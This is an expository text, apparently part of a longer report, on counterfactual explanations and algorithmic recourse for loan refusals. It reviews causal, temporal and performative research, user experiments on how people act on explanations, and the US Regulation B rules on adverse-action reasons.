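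For the other 22.2 per cent, no actionable counterfactual exists, however good the search. The lender can still tell them why it refused.

### The change survives its side effects

Suppose the applicant learns that $15,000 more income would have been enough and finds a job in another city that pays exactly that much more. They borrow $5,000 to pay for the move, then apply again with an income of $55,000, debt of $15,000 and the same late payment:

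$$(2 \times 5.5) - (3 \times 1.5) - (4 \times 1) = 2.5$$

The lender needs 4 points, so it refuses again. With the extra debt, the applicant would have needed an income of $62,500, or $22,500 more than before. The original counterfactual was true, but it described someone whose income had changed while their debt stayed the same.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that advice should describe actions rather than altered data. They represent an action as an intervention in a causal model, a set of equations showing how each feature depends on others. The cheapest set of actions $A$ solves

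$$\min_{A}\; \text{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') \neq h(x), \quad x' = F_A\bigl(F^{-1}(x)\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is the lender's decision and $x'$ is the person's data after the actions and all their consequences. $F$ stands for the causal equations, and $F_A$ for the same equations once the person has acted.

Their example uses the lender that also appears in Beckers's work, which approves a loan when income plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, which gives $200,000. Changing one feature at a time, they would need either $25,000 more income or $5,000 more savings. But suppose that people save 30 per cent of their income. The calculation then has three steps:

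1. Work out what is particular to this person. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so $2,500 of the savings came from somewhere else.
2. Apply the action, a raise of $10,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Savings become 30 per cent of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, or $28,000.

The new total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a $10,000 raise is enough. Side effects help this applicant, but they prevented the one who moved from succeeding. Karimi and colleagues prove that, except in special cases, acting on a counterfactual produces exactly the data it describes only if the changed features don't affect any others.

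The researchers also tested their method on 50 people from the German credit data whom a model had classed as risky. Advice that ignored causes required changes that were on average 39 per cent larger than those their method recommended with one type of model, and 65 per cent larger with another. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under that advice, but with the causal links taken into account he could apply the following year for $800 less. The changes were measured relative to each feature's range, so these percentages don't measure anyone's actual effort. The researchers also had to assume which features affect which.

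The main difficulty, as Karimi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the true causal model is usually unknown. They reply that a method without one still makes a causal assumption, either that the features don't affect each other or that people can change one feature and hold the rest fixed without effort. This is a fair point against ordinary counterfactuals, but it doesn't help a lender predict how a particular applicant will pay for a move.

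A single action may also change several features. Karimi and colleagues take an example from Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, in which finding a better-paid job changes both a person's income and how long they have been with their employer. If the lender values long employment, the higher income could raise the lender's score for that person while the shorter time with the employer lowers it. People can change other features, such as a credit score, only indirectly, so telling them to raise those features doesn't tell them what to do.

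Some simpler precautions need no causal model. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the features that must not change, or recommending a larger change than necessary as a buffer. The points-based lender could write, "You would be approved at $55,000 if your debt is no more than $10,000 and you have no new late payments." It could add that every extra $1,000 of debt requires another $1,500 of income. The applicant could then work out the effect of the moving loan before taking the job. These additions to the counterfactual are mostly factual information about how the lender scores people.

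### The applicant can bear the cost

Researchers use cost functions as rough substitutes for effort. Ustun and colleagues base theirs on changes in a person's percentile on each feature. In one version, the cost of an action is the largest percentile change it requires, so a cost of 0.25 means the person has to move past a quarter of the population on at least one feature. Another version gives changes near the top a higher cost, because moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves the share of people who earn more, while moving from the 50th to the 55th reduces it by only a tenth.

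By default, an equal change in rank counts as equally difficult for every feature, and neither version accounts for whether an applicant is caring for a parent or already works two jobs.

Such measures are more useful for comparing models. Ustun and colleagues trained one model on a full sample and another on the same sample without anyone under 35, to imitate the shortage of young adults in real credit data. Both models approved 10 per cent of people. To get approved, the median young adult needed a change of at least 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. The young adults were the same in both cases, so the lender's choice of training data had made it much harder for them to get a loan.

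People also differ in what they can change. Budde and colleagues therefore propose asking applicants what they can change before the search begins. An applicant could rule out some features completely (a hard constraint) and rank or score the others by how difficult they would be to change (a soft constraint).

The researchers tested the effect of hard constraints on an artificial loan dataset modelled on the German credit data. Applicants could in principle change four features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The researchers simulated people's answers by choosing the available features at random. An exact solver then searched for advice that would get the loan approved and lead to a realistic profile, meaning one at least as common in the data as the applicant's current profile.

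| Features the person can change | Share of people who got working advice | Average cost of that advice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.057 |
| 3 | 79.6% | 0.070 |
| 2 | 53.9% | 0.078 |
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.077 |

The average effort needed to follow the advice hardly rises as people have fewer features they can change, but this average leaves out everyone who got no working advice. A lender that monitored only this figure might conclude that its advice still worked well. Some of the failures occurred because the advice had to produce a realistic profile. Without that requirement, more people got advice, though the trend was similar. A faster solver that treated realism as a preference found advice for 99.1 per cent of people with two changeable features, but fewer than half of the resulting profiles were realistic.

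Soft constraints left fewer applicants without advice. When simulated applicants only ranked the four features, the exact solver still found advice for 95.9 per cent of them. That advice included the person's least preferred feature in 39 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on how heavily the solver penalised difficult changes, compared with 61 per cent without rankings. If "hard to change" means "impossible" for some of these people, a lender that collects only rankings will overestimate how many it has helped.

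Budde and colleagues also show how such differences can create unfairness that an audit would miss if it assumed everyone could change the same features. In one simulation, race had no effect on anyone's finances but affected which features people were likely to be able to change. The advice then differed between racial groups in how much effort it required and how realistic it was, and non-white women fared worst. The researchers built the inequality into the simulation, so the result shows that the problem can arise but not how common it is.

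Personalising counterfactual explanations makes their advice more realistic, but it doesn't make more people eligible for loans. Someone who can change only one feature may learn that no change they can make would get them a loan. Budde and colleagues suggest that governments or other third parties could then take on part of the burden, though that might encourage people to exaggerate their difficulties.

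### The promise holds when the applicant returns

A person may need years to follow a piece of advice. Suppose the applicant takes two years to reach an income of $55,000, and rising living costs increase their debt from $10,000 to $12,000 in that time. Their score is then 3.4, and the lender refuses them again under the same formula.

De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, study how advice can stop working when the model stays fixed but people's circumstances follow a trend. This can happen even with methods that allow for causal links and some uncertainty about the applicant's data. The exception is a world without such trends, which the researchers consider unlikely. In their simulations, the share of advice that still worked after 50 time steps fell as the trend became stronger.

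De Toni and colleagues recommend searching for an action that will work at the time the person expects to complete it. This requires forecasting how the person's other features will change, and the advice is only as good as that forecast. Because chance events also make it impossible to calculate the best advice for one individual in advance, their method relies on what tends to happen to similar people.

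Time can also help. If the points-based lender ignores late payments after a few years, the applicant will eventually reach 5 points with the same income and debt. Waiting may be the easiest option, but a search that treats the late payment as permanent will never find it.

Lenders also change their models. If the pass mark rises from 4 points to 5, the applicant needs $60,000 instead of $55,000. Earlier studies of such updates mostly treated them as independent of the advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) points out that the advice can itself cause the change. If enough people follow it, the data that the lender later uses to retrain its model will be different.

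One example is a company that screens applicants for software jobs. Its model has learned that good programmers often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The company could advise a rejected applicant either to get the degree or to post more code. But an applicant can use software to post trivial changes every day and look active without learning anything.

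Suppose 100 applicants have busy profiles, 80 of them are qualified, and the company interviews any group in which at least half are qualified. If 100 unqualified applicants then follow the advice and automate their activity, only 80 of the 200 people with busy profiles are qualified, or 40 per cent. A retrained model would reject the whole group. The people who followed the advice would gain nothing, and the 80 qualified applicants would lose their interviews.

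The degree is safer because studying gives people skills, so a degree should remain a good sign that someone is qualified even when more applicants have one. König and colleagues prove that advice stays valid after retraining if knowing what advice a person followed doesn't help predict whether they are qualified once their new data are known. Advice can fail this test when it tells people to change an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, rather than a cause. It can also fail when such effects determine who gets which advice. In König and colleagues' experiments, ordinary counterfactuals often became invalid after retraining, as did the causal advice of Karimi and colleagues. Advice that targeted only causes stayed valid in a wide range of settings.

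A lender could avoid the problem for a while by promising to apply today's formula to anyone who returns within a set period, such as a year. That would protect applicants, but the lender would have to keep the promise even to people whose ability to repay had not improved.

### The applicant's real prospects improve

Suppose the applicant pays off the $10,000 by borrowing from a cousin, and the cousin's loan doesn't appear on any credit file. Their score rises from 1 to 4, and the lender approves them. They still owe as much as before, so they are no more likely to repay, and the lender's loan adds to their debt.

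*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the actual outcome the model is meant to predict. In one example, a hospital uses visitors' symptoms to estimate whether they have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in but is just as infectious as before, whereas vaccination lowers the risk of having Covid.

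Their method searches for the cheapest action $a$ that makes improvement likely enough:

$$\min_{a}\; \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(Y = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge \gamma$$

Here $Y$ is the real outcome, such as repaying a loan, $do(a)$ means the person carries out action $a$, and $\gamma$ is the required probability of success. Ordinary counterfactuals use the model's prediction instead of $Y$.

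Improvement doesn't guarantee acceptance, because a model can fail to recognise it. But if the model remains accurate after people have acted, the probability of acceptance is at least

$$\frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

where $t$ is the predicted probability above which the model approves someone. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $t = 0.5$, at least 90 per cent of people who follow the advice will be accepted. König and colleagues recommend telling people this probability instead of making an unconditional promise.

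The comparison used four artificial or partly artificial datasets whose true causes were known. Where people could easily game the model, ordinary counterfactuals got them accepted, but almost none of them improved. On a dataset about programmers, the ordinary counterfactuals recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, while the improvement method recommended a degree or more experience. Following the improvement method took more effort, but other models trained on the same data nearly always accepted the people who did so too. Those models were unlikely to accept people who had followed the ordinary counterfactuals.

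These results assume that the researchers know the causes of the outcome. A real lender only partly knows why people repay their loans, so it may label an easy and effective action as gaming, or label gaming as an effective action.

The improvement method also conflicts with the applicant's interests, because it withholds the easiest way to get a loan. König and colleagues think that improvement benefits both sides, because applicants won't waste effort on changes that a later model ignores. They accept that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose. Gaming is also hard to object to when the lender is wrong about the applicant. Someone whose recorded late payment is a clerical error doesn't need to become a better borrower. König and colleagues would give such applicants additional explanations to help them contest the decision.

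### Reason codes under the same test

Factual explanations can be actionable or not in much the same way. If the points-based lender sends the reason code "late payments, debt", the applicant can do nothing about the late payments. They could win approval by reducing the debt, but only if they clear all of it, and the code doesn't include that condition.

Cheon and colleagues measure how useful a listed feature is with a responsiveness score:

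$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x + a) = \text{approval} \mid a \in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

$A_j(x)$ contains every possible change to feature $j$, together with its unavoidable effects on other features. The score is the share of these changes that lead to approval. If the applicant can reduce the debt in steps of $1,000, there are ten possible reductions and only the largest leads to approval, so debt has a score of 0.1. The late payment has a score of 0.

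The researchers then imitated common industry practice by listing the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME attributions for every refused person in three credit datasets. They checked whether changing any one of the four alone could win approval. The table shows the results for logistic regression.

| Dataset | People who could succeed by changing one feature | SHAP list includes such a feature | LIME list includes such a feature | SHAP list limited to changeable features |
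|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% | 29.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% | 66.9% |

On the FICO data, 77.3 per cent of the SHAP lists and 92.7 per cent of the LIME lists contained no feature that would have helped if changed on its own. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions can mislead people in this way in the worst case, and these figures suggest that they often do with ordinary credit models. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, improved the lists but still left many people without a useful item.

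The reason codes aren't responsible for all of these failures. In the FICO data, 22.2 per cent of refused people had no route to approval at all, and another 36.8 per cent had to change at least two features together. For these 59 per cent, neither a list of reason codes nor a counterfactual that changed one feature could have passed the test. The test may also be too strict for people who need two changes, since a list might name both of the right features and still count as a failure. The reason codes are more clearly at fault in the German credit data, where nearly three quarters of refused people could have succeeded with a single change that SHAP never listed.

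Even a list with the right feature can mislead people if it omits the direction and size of the change needed. Cheon and colleagues examined 23,459 people whom an XGBoost model refused in a more detailed version of the Give Me Some Credit data. One was using 99 per cent of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66 per cent or at 50 per cent, but not at 55. Another earned $4,100 a month and, if only their income changed, would have been approved only by earning at least $581 less. Fewer than 7 per cent of the SHAP and LIME lists included a feature that could lead to approval on its own, would still do so at any value beyond some threshold, and had to change in the direction most people would expect.

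A counterfactual would have given these two people correct figures but might not have served them much better. Someone who reads that 66 per cent would be enough will naturally assume that 55 per cent is better still. "You would have been approved if you had earned $581 less" is true, but it is bad advice. The model causes this problem, and a lender could avoid it by using a model whose score never falls when income rises.

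Cheon and colleagues propose building reason codes from responsiveness scores instead of attributions. The person could get approved by changing any one of the listed features and leaving the rest as they are. The list looks like an ordinary reason code, but the lender selects the features by asking what would happen if each one changed. On the FICO data with logistic regression, only 41.0 per cent of refused people would get a list, with 2.3 features on average. The list would still need to include how much each feature has to change.

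Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation from applicants who can do nothing to reverse a refusal, and alerting the developers or a regulator. Withholding it would spare applicants false hope, but it could also hide mistakes, such as someone else's bankruptcy on an applicant's file.

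## Experiments on what people do after a refusal

A refused applicant has to decide what to change, make the change and apply again. Most experiments on explanations only ask people to predict a model's output, judge someone else's case or rate what they read. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) suggests that this is because a realistic test needs people who feel that a machine has treated them unfairly in a decision about their own lives, which researchers can't easily stage. Upadhyay and colleagues tested the planning step more simply by asking people to advise a rejected applicant.

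### A rejected intern and a course timetable

Participants played career counsellors at a college. In each task they saw the résumé of a student whom a company had rejected for an internship, along with an explanation of the rejection, presented as feedback from the hiring manager. The résumé showed the student's experience in each of four skills, such as calculus or statistics, on a scale of zero to five stars. Participants then chose up to four courses for the student from a timetable covering the next three semesters. Each course added one star to one skill.

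A good plan had to get the student accepted as soon as possible. The researchers told participants that the students were struggling to pay their rent and might have to drop out if they were evicted. Participants earned 10 cents for a successful plan if the student could finish the courses in one semester, 5 cents for two semesters, 1 cent for three, and nothing for a failed plan. No successful plan took less than two semesters.

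A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability, decided who got the internship. Its weights for the four skills were 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so one star in the most important skill counted as much as four in the least important. The model knew nothing about the timetable or the rent, and neither did the methods that produced the explanations:

- The counterfactual gave the star ratings of the most similar résumé that the model would have accepted.
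- The reason codes listed the three skills with the largest weights, in order but without figures.

For each student, seven combinations of courses would lead to acceptance. In some tasks the timetable fitted the advice, and the student could complete any of the seven in two semesters. In others the timetable clashed with the advice, and the student could complete only one combination in two semesters, while the one in the counterfactual took three. The timetable also clashed with the reason codes in these tasks, because there was no first-semester course for the most important skill.

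### Equal success, slower plans

Because counterfactuals describe a complete solution, Upadhyay and colleagues expected them to get more students accepted. However, they also expected counterfactuals to produce slower plans when the timetable clashed. Every participant worked with both kinds of explanation, and the analysis covers the 100 people who passed the attention checks.

| | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
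|---|---|---|
| Students accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Average semesters when the timetable fitted | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Average semesters when the timetable clashed | 2.90 | 2.47 |

The difference in acceptance rates was not significant, but both differences in speed were. The averages include only successful plans, all of which took two or three semesters. So under a clash, about 90 per cent of the successful plans made with a counterfactual took three semesters, compared with about 47 per cent of those made with reason codes.

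Participants' descriptions of how they chose courses suggest the cause. Most people given a counterfactual followed it closely. People given reason codes usually started with the top skill on the list, but if its courses came too late, many moved on to the next skill. They also mentioned time more often. A counterfactual gives one complete route but doesn't show what could replace any part of it, so anyone who leaves the route has to guess. A ranked list shows people what to try next, although it doesn't give them a complete route.

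A minority departed from the changes the counterfactual suggested in order to save time. Some of them assumed that a larger suggested improvement meant a more important skill, but a counterfactual doesn't show how important each skill is. Such guesses may explain why more than a fifth of the plans made with counterfactuals failed, even though copying the counterfactual would always have worked.

The same thing could happen with a loan. Upadhyay and colleagues imagine an applicant who learns that $10,000 more income would have been enough, but who can't work more shifts because of childcare. The applicant might have succeeded by using less of their credit limit instead, for example by paying for some purchases by debit card. The counterfactual gives them no reason to think of this, but a reason code that mentioned credit use might prompt them to.

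These results seem to conflict with Lee and Chew's finding that counterfactuals made people less likely to follow wrong advice about stroke survivors' movements. But participants in Lee and Chew's study could check the advice against videos of the movements. In the course-planning task, the counterfactual was itself the advice, and participants could not check whether another plan would work.

Seventy-four per cent of participants said they preferred the counterfactual explanation, often because it gave exact numbers. Some of the others said that reason codes left them more choice. As in the Dublin experiments, people clearly preferred counterfactuals but did not perform clearly better with them.

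### More figures or more routes

In a second experiment, also with 100 people in the analysis, Upadhyay and colleagues tried to improve on reason codes with a feature attribution, a bar chart showing the relative size of the four weights. Acceptance did not differ significantly, at 81.0 per cent with the chart and 79.2 per cent with reason codes. When the timetable clashed, plans made with the chart were slightly slower, at 2.62 semesters against 2.52.

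The chart seems to have led some people to focus too much on the top skill. One participant took two courses in astronomy because its bar was almost twice as long as the others. The slowdown was clear only among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking, perhaps because they paid more attention to the bars. Even so, 76 per cent of participants preferred the chart.

The third experiment, with 102 people in the analysis, compared reason codes with two counterfactuals shown side by side.

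| | Two counterfactuals | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Students accepted | 88.1% | 72.3% |
| Average semesters when both routes fitted | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Average semesters when one route fitted | 2.13 | 2.34 |
| Average semesters when neither route fitted | 2.95 | 2.36 |

Showing people a second counterfactual helped considerably. Acceptance was higher than with reason codes regardless of the timetable, and when only one route was fast, most people chose it. But when both routes were slow, people nearly always followed one of them. Some said they had no choice, although participants given reason codes often found faster plans.

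Which result matters more depends on how much a delay matters to the student. Measured by the experiment's bonuses, reason codes did better under a clash. If the overall acceptance rates also applied there, participants earned an average of about 2.6 cents per plan with reason codes and 1.1 cents with two counterfactuals. But the researchers chose to pay five times as much for a two-semester plan as for a three-semester one. A student who could afford another semester's rent might sensibly prefer the better chance of acceptance.

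### How far the result extends

Upadhyay and colleagues built the clash into the task, so their experiments show that counterfactuals can lead people to worse plans, but not how often they do. They accept this and call their finding an existence proof. They argue that clashes are likely in real life, because no lender can know everything that affects an applicant's choices. That is plausible, but someone whose circumstances fit the advice would do slightly better with the counterfactual.

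The reason codes were also unusually good. They ranked skills by their true weights in the model, students could improve every skill listed, and every extra star helped. Lenders' reason codes can be much less helpful, since the lists that Cheon and colleagues tested often contained no single feature whose change would have reversed the refusal.

The missing amounts also mattered less than they would for a loan. Every rejected student needed at least three more stars, and participants could choose four courses, so they could choose all four in important skills and have a good chance of success without knowing the threshold. A loan applicant given only a reason code has no similar guide to how much to change.

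The model had only four features with fixed weights, so participants could also safely swap one skill for another. In a model where the effect of income depends on debt, people might not be able to tell from a single ranking which swaps would work. The students were invented, so nobody took a course, paid for one or lived with the consequences of a bad plan.

### One value or a range

A lender could also allow applicants more flexibility by giving a range of values. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested this with 252 people who imagined that an automated system had refused them a loan. The system considered the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, and the amount and term of the loan. One version of the explanation gave a single value for each feature, such as an income of $854. The other gave a range, such as $412 to $1,013,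 and guaranteed approval to anyone within all four ranges. Different groups saw the explanation as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines.

Each participant answered four questions of each of these kinds:

- Which of three changes is most likely to get this application approved?
- Would the system approve this new application?
- Which feature of this approved application could most easily cause a refusal if it changed slightly?

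The last kind matters because a person's circumstances can shift between making a change and reapplying.

| Average score | Single value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confidence in predictions (out of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 |

The format had no clear effect on the number of correct answers, but people given number lines finished the questions in 6.0 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 minutes for people given sentences.

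Participants who saw single values often judged an application by how close it was to those values. This is unreliable because a nearby application can still be on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Many participants who saw ranges checked whether each value was inside its range, and some noticed how much room was left before the limit.

The advantage is far larger than in the experiment on Dutch house prices, where ranges and single values barely differed. This is probably because VanNostrand and colleagues left the explanation on the screen during the questions, so people could find many of the answers in the ranges. In the house-price experiment, participants had to predict the model's output before seeing an explanation. The loan result therefore shows that people can use a range they have in front of them, but not that they have learned how the model works. This is still useful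 to applicants, because they can keep the lender's letter and refer to it.

People who rated their understanding higher also tended to answer more questions correctly. But the analysis combined people who saw ranges with those who saw single values. Ranges raised both the ratings and the number of correct answers, which could produce much of this link even if people judged their own understanding poorly.

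The experiment did not test factual explanations, but participants' comments suggest that some would have welcomed an explanation of why the changes made sense. Of the 252 participants, 69 were confused about why the suggested values had been chosen, especially when the advice seemed backwards, such as asking for a larger loan to get approval. A few suspected the lender of being predatory.

### Whether people would follow the advice

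An applicant may understand advice and still not follow it. Search methods are usually built on the assumption that people will accept and act on the change with the smallest computed distance from their current situation. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) note in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* that this assumption had not been verified, and they tested it with 362 people.

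A year later, two of them and another colleague wrote that recent studies cast doubt on the assumption (Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima, 2025, *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection*). They proposed a formula that also includes how relevant each feature is to the decision criteria. It would favour changes that make sense as answers to the refusal, even if other changes are smaller.

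The cost functions meant to measure effort have had little testing. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had seriously compared them, either by computation or with people. A lender that uses one therefore has little evidence that the "easiest" change it finds is the one an applicant would choose.

Taking a person's preferences into account may help. In a small study reported in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), annotators saw the details and preferences of 100 invented people and judged whether the advice for each seemed reasonable. They approved of 60 per cent of the advice from the paper's own method, which allows for uncertainty about what each person finds hard, and 33 per cent of the advice from an established method. The study didn't test whether real people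 would find the advice reasonable for themselves.

Willingness may also depend on how people feel about the refusal. In another study, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima asked 534 people to imagine that an AI system had turned them down for a car loan. Those who initially rejected the decision found the advice less reasonable and less feasible, and they still tended to reject the decision after reading the advice. The researchers measured this initial attitude rather than assigning it, so other differences between participants may explain part of the result.

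Some people did change their minds, and their comments suggest they did so when they thought the advice explained the lender's criteria or gave them a realistic plan. A factual explanation can also explain the criteria, and some people may need one before they will consider any advice.

### Naming an action

"You would be approved if you earned more than $42,000" describes a result but not how to achieve it. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, propose adding the actions that lead there. They define a directive explanation as

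$$(x, c, \pi, f, y, y')$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's current data, $c$ is the altered data, $f$ is the model, $y$ is the refusal and $y'$ is the approval. The policy $\pi$ is new, and specifies what to do at each stage on the way from $x$ to $c$. Planning software can look for a good policy using each action's cost and its probability of leading to each possible next situation. For example, a policy for clearing a debt might be to ask for overtime first, and to sell the car only if no overtime is available after six months.

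Singh and colleagues wanted to find out whether people would like such explanations, so they wrote three versions for each of 15 loan decisions. One was an ordinary counterfactual, one suggested a general kind of action, such as reducing total debt, and one named a specific action, such as paying off a car loan. Fifty-four people imagined being loan officers and ranked the versions by how likely they would be to use each one with the customer. They ranked the specific action first about 50 per cent of the time, the general one 26 per cent and the counterfactual 24 per cent.

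Random choice would have put each version first a third of the time, so only the specific actions were clearly popular. General advice did about as well as a plain counterfactual. Preferences also varied with the person, the loan decision and how feasible the action seemed. The participants were choosing what to tell someone else, and a loan officer may be more willing to recommend selling a car than the customer would be to sell it.

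Specific advice also depends more on facts the lender may not have. Paying off a car loan early could incur a fee or use up money the applicant needs for rent. In the course-planning experiments, most people followed a detailed recommendation even when it took too long, so loan applicants might also follow specific advice that is wrong for them. A general suggestion is less popular, but it leaves the applicant free to choose a method that suits them.

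### Letting people steer the search

Applicants know their own circumstances, so a program could let them control which counterfactuals it looks for. Upadhyay and colleagues describe one such program, GAM Coach, in which people say which features they can change and how hard each change would be. In its user studies, people found it useful and preferred its personalised plans to the default ones. Two later experiments measured people's performance rather than their opinions.

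In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology gave 64 students half an hour to work out how a model used features labelled only A to E. Everyone could ask for new sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. One group could use sliders to adjust how readily the program changed each feature, or to prevent it from changing a feature at all. The program moved the sliders at random for a second group, and they stayed fixed for a third.

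| Average score | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |

Students with control explored the most, but they were also the most frustrated, and they were no better at understanding the model and no more satisfied with the explanations than the others. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that operating the sliders took effort away from studying the results, and they recommend more guidance. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) presents a guided interface for a fictional loan, as an alternative to leaving people to explore on their own.

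The students in the Karlsruhe task, though, had no personal reason to prefer one change over another, such as needing to keep feature B unchanged because of childcare or rent. The study therefore shows that control doesn't automatically help people understand a model, but it doesn't test whether control helps them find a plan that fits their lives.

A game in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. As in Kuhl and colleagues' earlier game, players had to feed an alien well, but each leaf used up part of a limited budget. Players chose how many leaves of each plant the program could consider, and after a failed attempt they could press a help button to get a counterfactual. Two groups had this help, each from a different search method, and a control group had none.

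The analysis covered 70 people. Both groups that received help scored higher than the control group and were better at identifying which plants mattered. Players who used UFCE, the researchers' own method, also scored higher than those who used DiCE and rated the suggestions they received more actionable (3.85 against 3.39). Trust in the system's predictions did not differ significantly among the three groups.

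The comparison between the two methods is less reliable than the comparison with no help. After checking for inattention and technical faults, the researchers removed 10 of the 36 players who had used DiCE but only 3 of the 23 who had used UFCE, so the remaining players in the two groups may have differed in more than the method they used.

The game also can't show that steering helped, because no group received counterfactuals without being able to steer them. The players with help may have done better because they had suggestions and the control group had none. Testing this would require a third group with the same budget, whose suggestions ignored the players' choices.

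## Credit scoring in practice: what the law asks and what people report

Lenders have less freedom than the researchers in the experiments to choose how they explain a refusal, because the law sets a minimum for what they must tell applicants. US law requires factual reasons. European Union law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions but does not specify its form, and the EU's highest court has mentioned counterfactual information as one possibility.

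### What a US lender must write

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Under its *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal must normally be in writing and include a notice about discrimination law and the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender. The lender must also either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them.

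A lender must give its principal reasons and can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The points-based lender would break this rule if its only explanation were "you got 1 point and needed 4", even though that is true and gives the pass mark. It could comply by writing "late payments, debt", if those were the principal reasons.

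Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender giving a reason need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must name a principal factor even when the connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with "age of automobile". The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. A lawful notice can therefore leave out both the direction and the size of the change that would have led to approval.

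A counterfactual would supply these, but a lender couldn't safely send one instead of the reasons, because the commentary forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. If the late payment was also a principal reason, a notice saying only "You would have been approved with $15,000 more income" would be incomplete. Nothing in the section stops a lender from adding the figure to its list of reasons.

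The US rules also cover a case that counterfactuals handle badly. Some lenders automatically refuse anyone with a particular mark on their record, such as a bankruptcy, and they must name that mark when they refuse someone because of it. The applicant with both a low income and a bankruptcy would therefore learn about the bankruptcy from a US notice, but not from a list of single changes that would each lead to approval.

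### Two lawful lists for one refusal

The commentary describes two ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons. In both, the lender finds the features on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One method uses the average for people who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

Suppose the applicants whom the points-based lender only just approves have an average income of $60,000, debt of $5,000 and 1.5 late payments. The averages for all applicants are $60,000 in income, $10,000 in debt and 0.25 late payments. The table converts these averages to points.

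| | Refused applicant | People just approved | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Debt | −3 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Late payments | −4 | −6 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 4.5 | 8 |

Compared with people who were barely approved, the applicant is 4 points behind on income and 1.5 behind on debt, but ahead on late payments, so the reasons are "income, debt". Compared with all applicants, they are 4 points behind on income, 3 behind on late payments and level on debt, so the reasons become "income, late payments".

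The lender may use either method. Only the first list mentions debt, which the applicant could have cleared to get the loan. The second points them to a late payment that they can't undo. The comparison group can therefore matter as much to the applicant as whether the wording is factual or counterfactual. The first method's explanation is also contrastive without using an "if", since it cites differences between the applicant and real people who got the loan.

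Cheon and colleagues propose listing features by how often changing them would lead to approval. This method fits these rules less easily. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, and a lender using this one could not be sure of meeting that standard. The lender also could not withhold the explanation from people who have no route to approval, because they too are entitled to the reasons for their denial.

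When a lender has used a credit score in refusing someone, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, can require it to disclose the score and a second list, which gives the key factors that lowered the score. The list has up to four factors, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the person. It explains the score rather than the lender's decision, and according to the CFPB it doesn't replace the lender's own reasons.

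### The US rules in late 2026

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. Circular 2022-03 covered refusals based on complex algorithms. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), the agency told lenders that take their reasons from its sample forms not to use a sample reason unless it specifically and accurately describes the actual principal reason. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

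The regulation and its commentary remain in effect, and they contain no exception for complex models. A lender that uses a neural network must still give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors the system scored, but lenders no longer have official guidance on how to do so.

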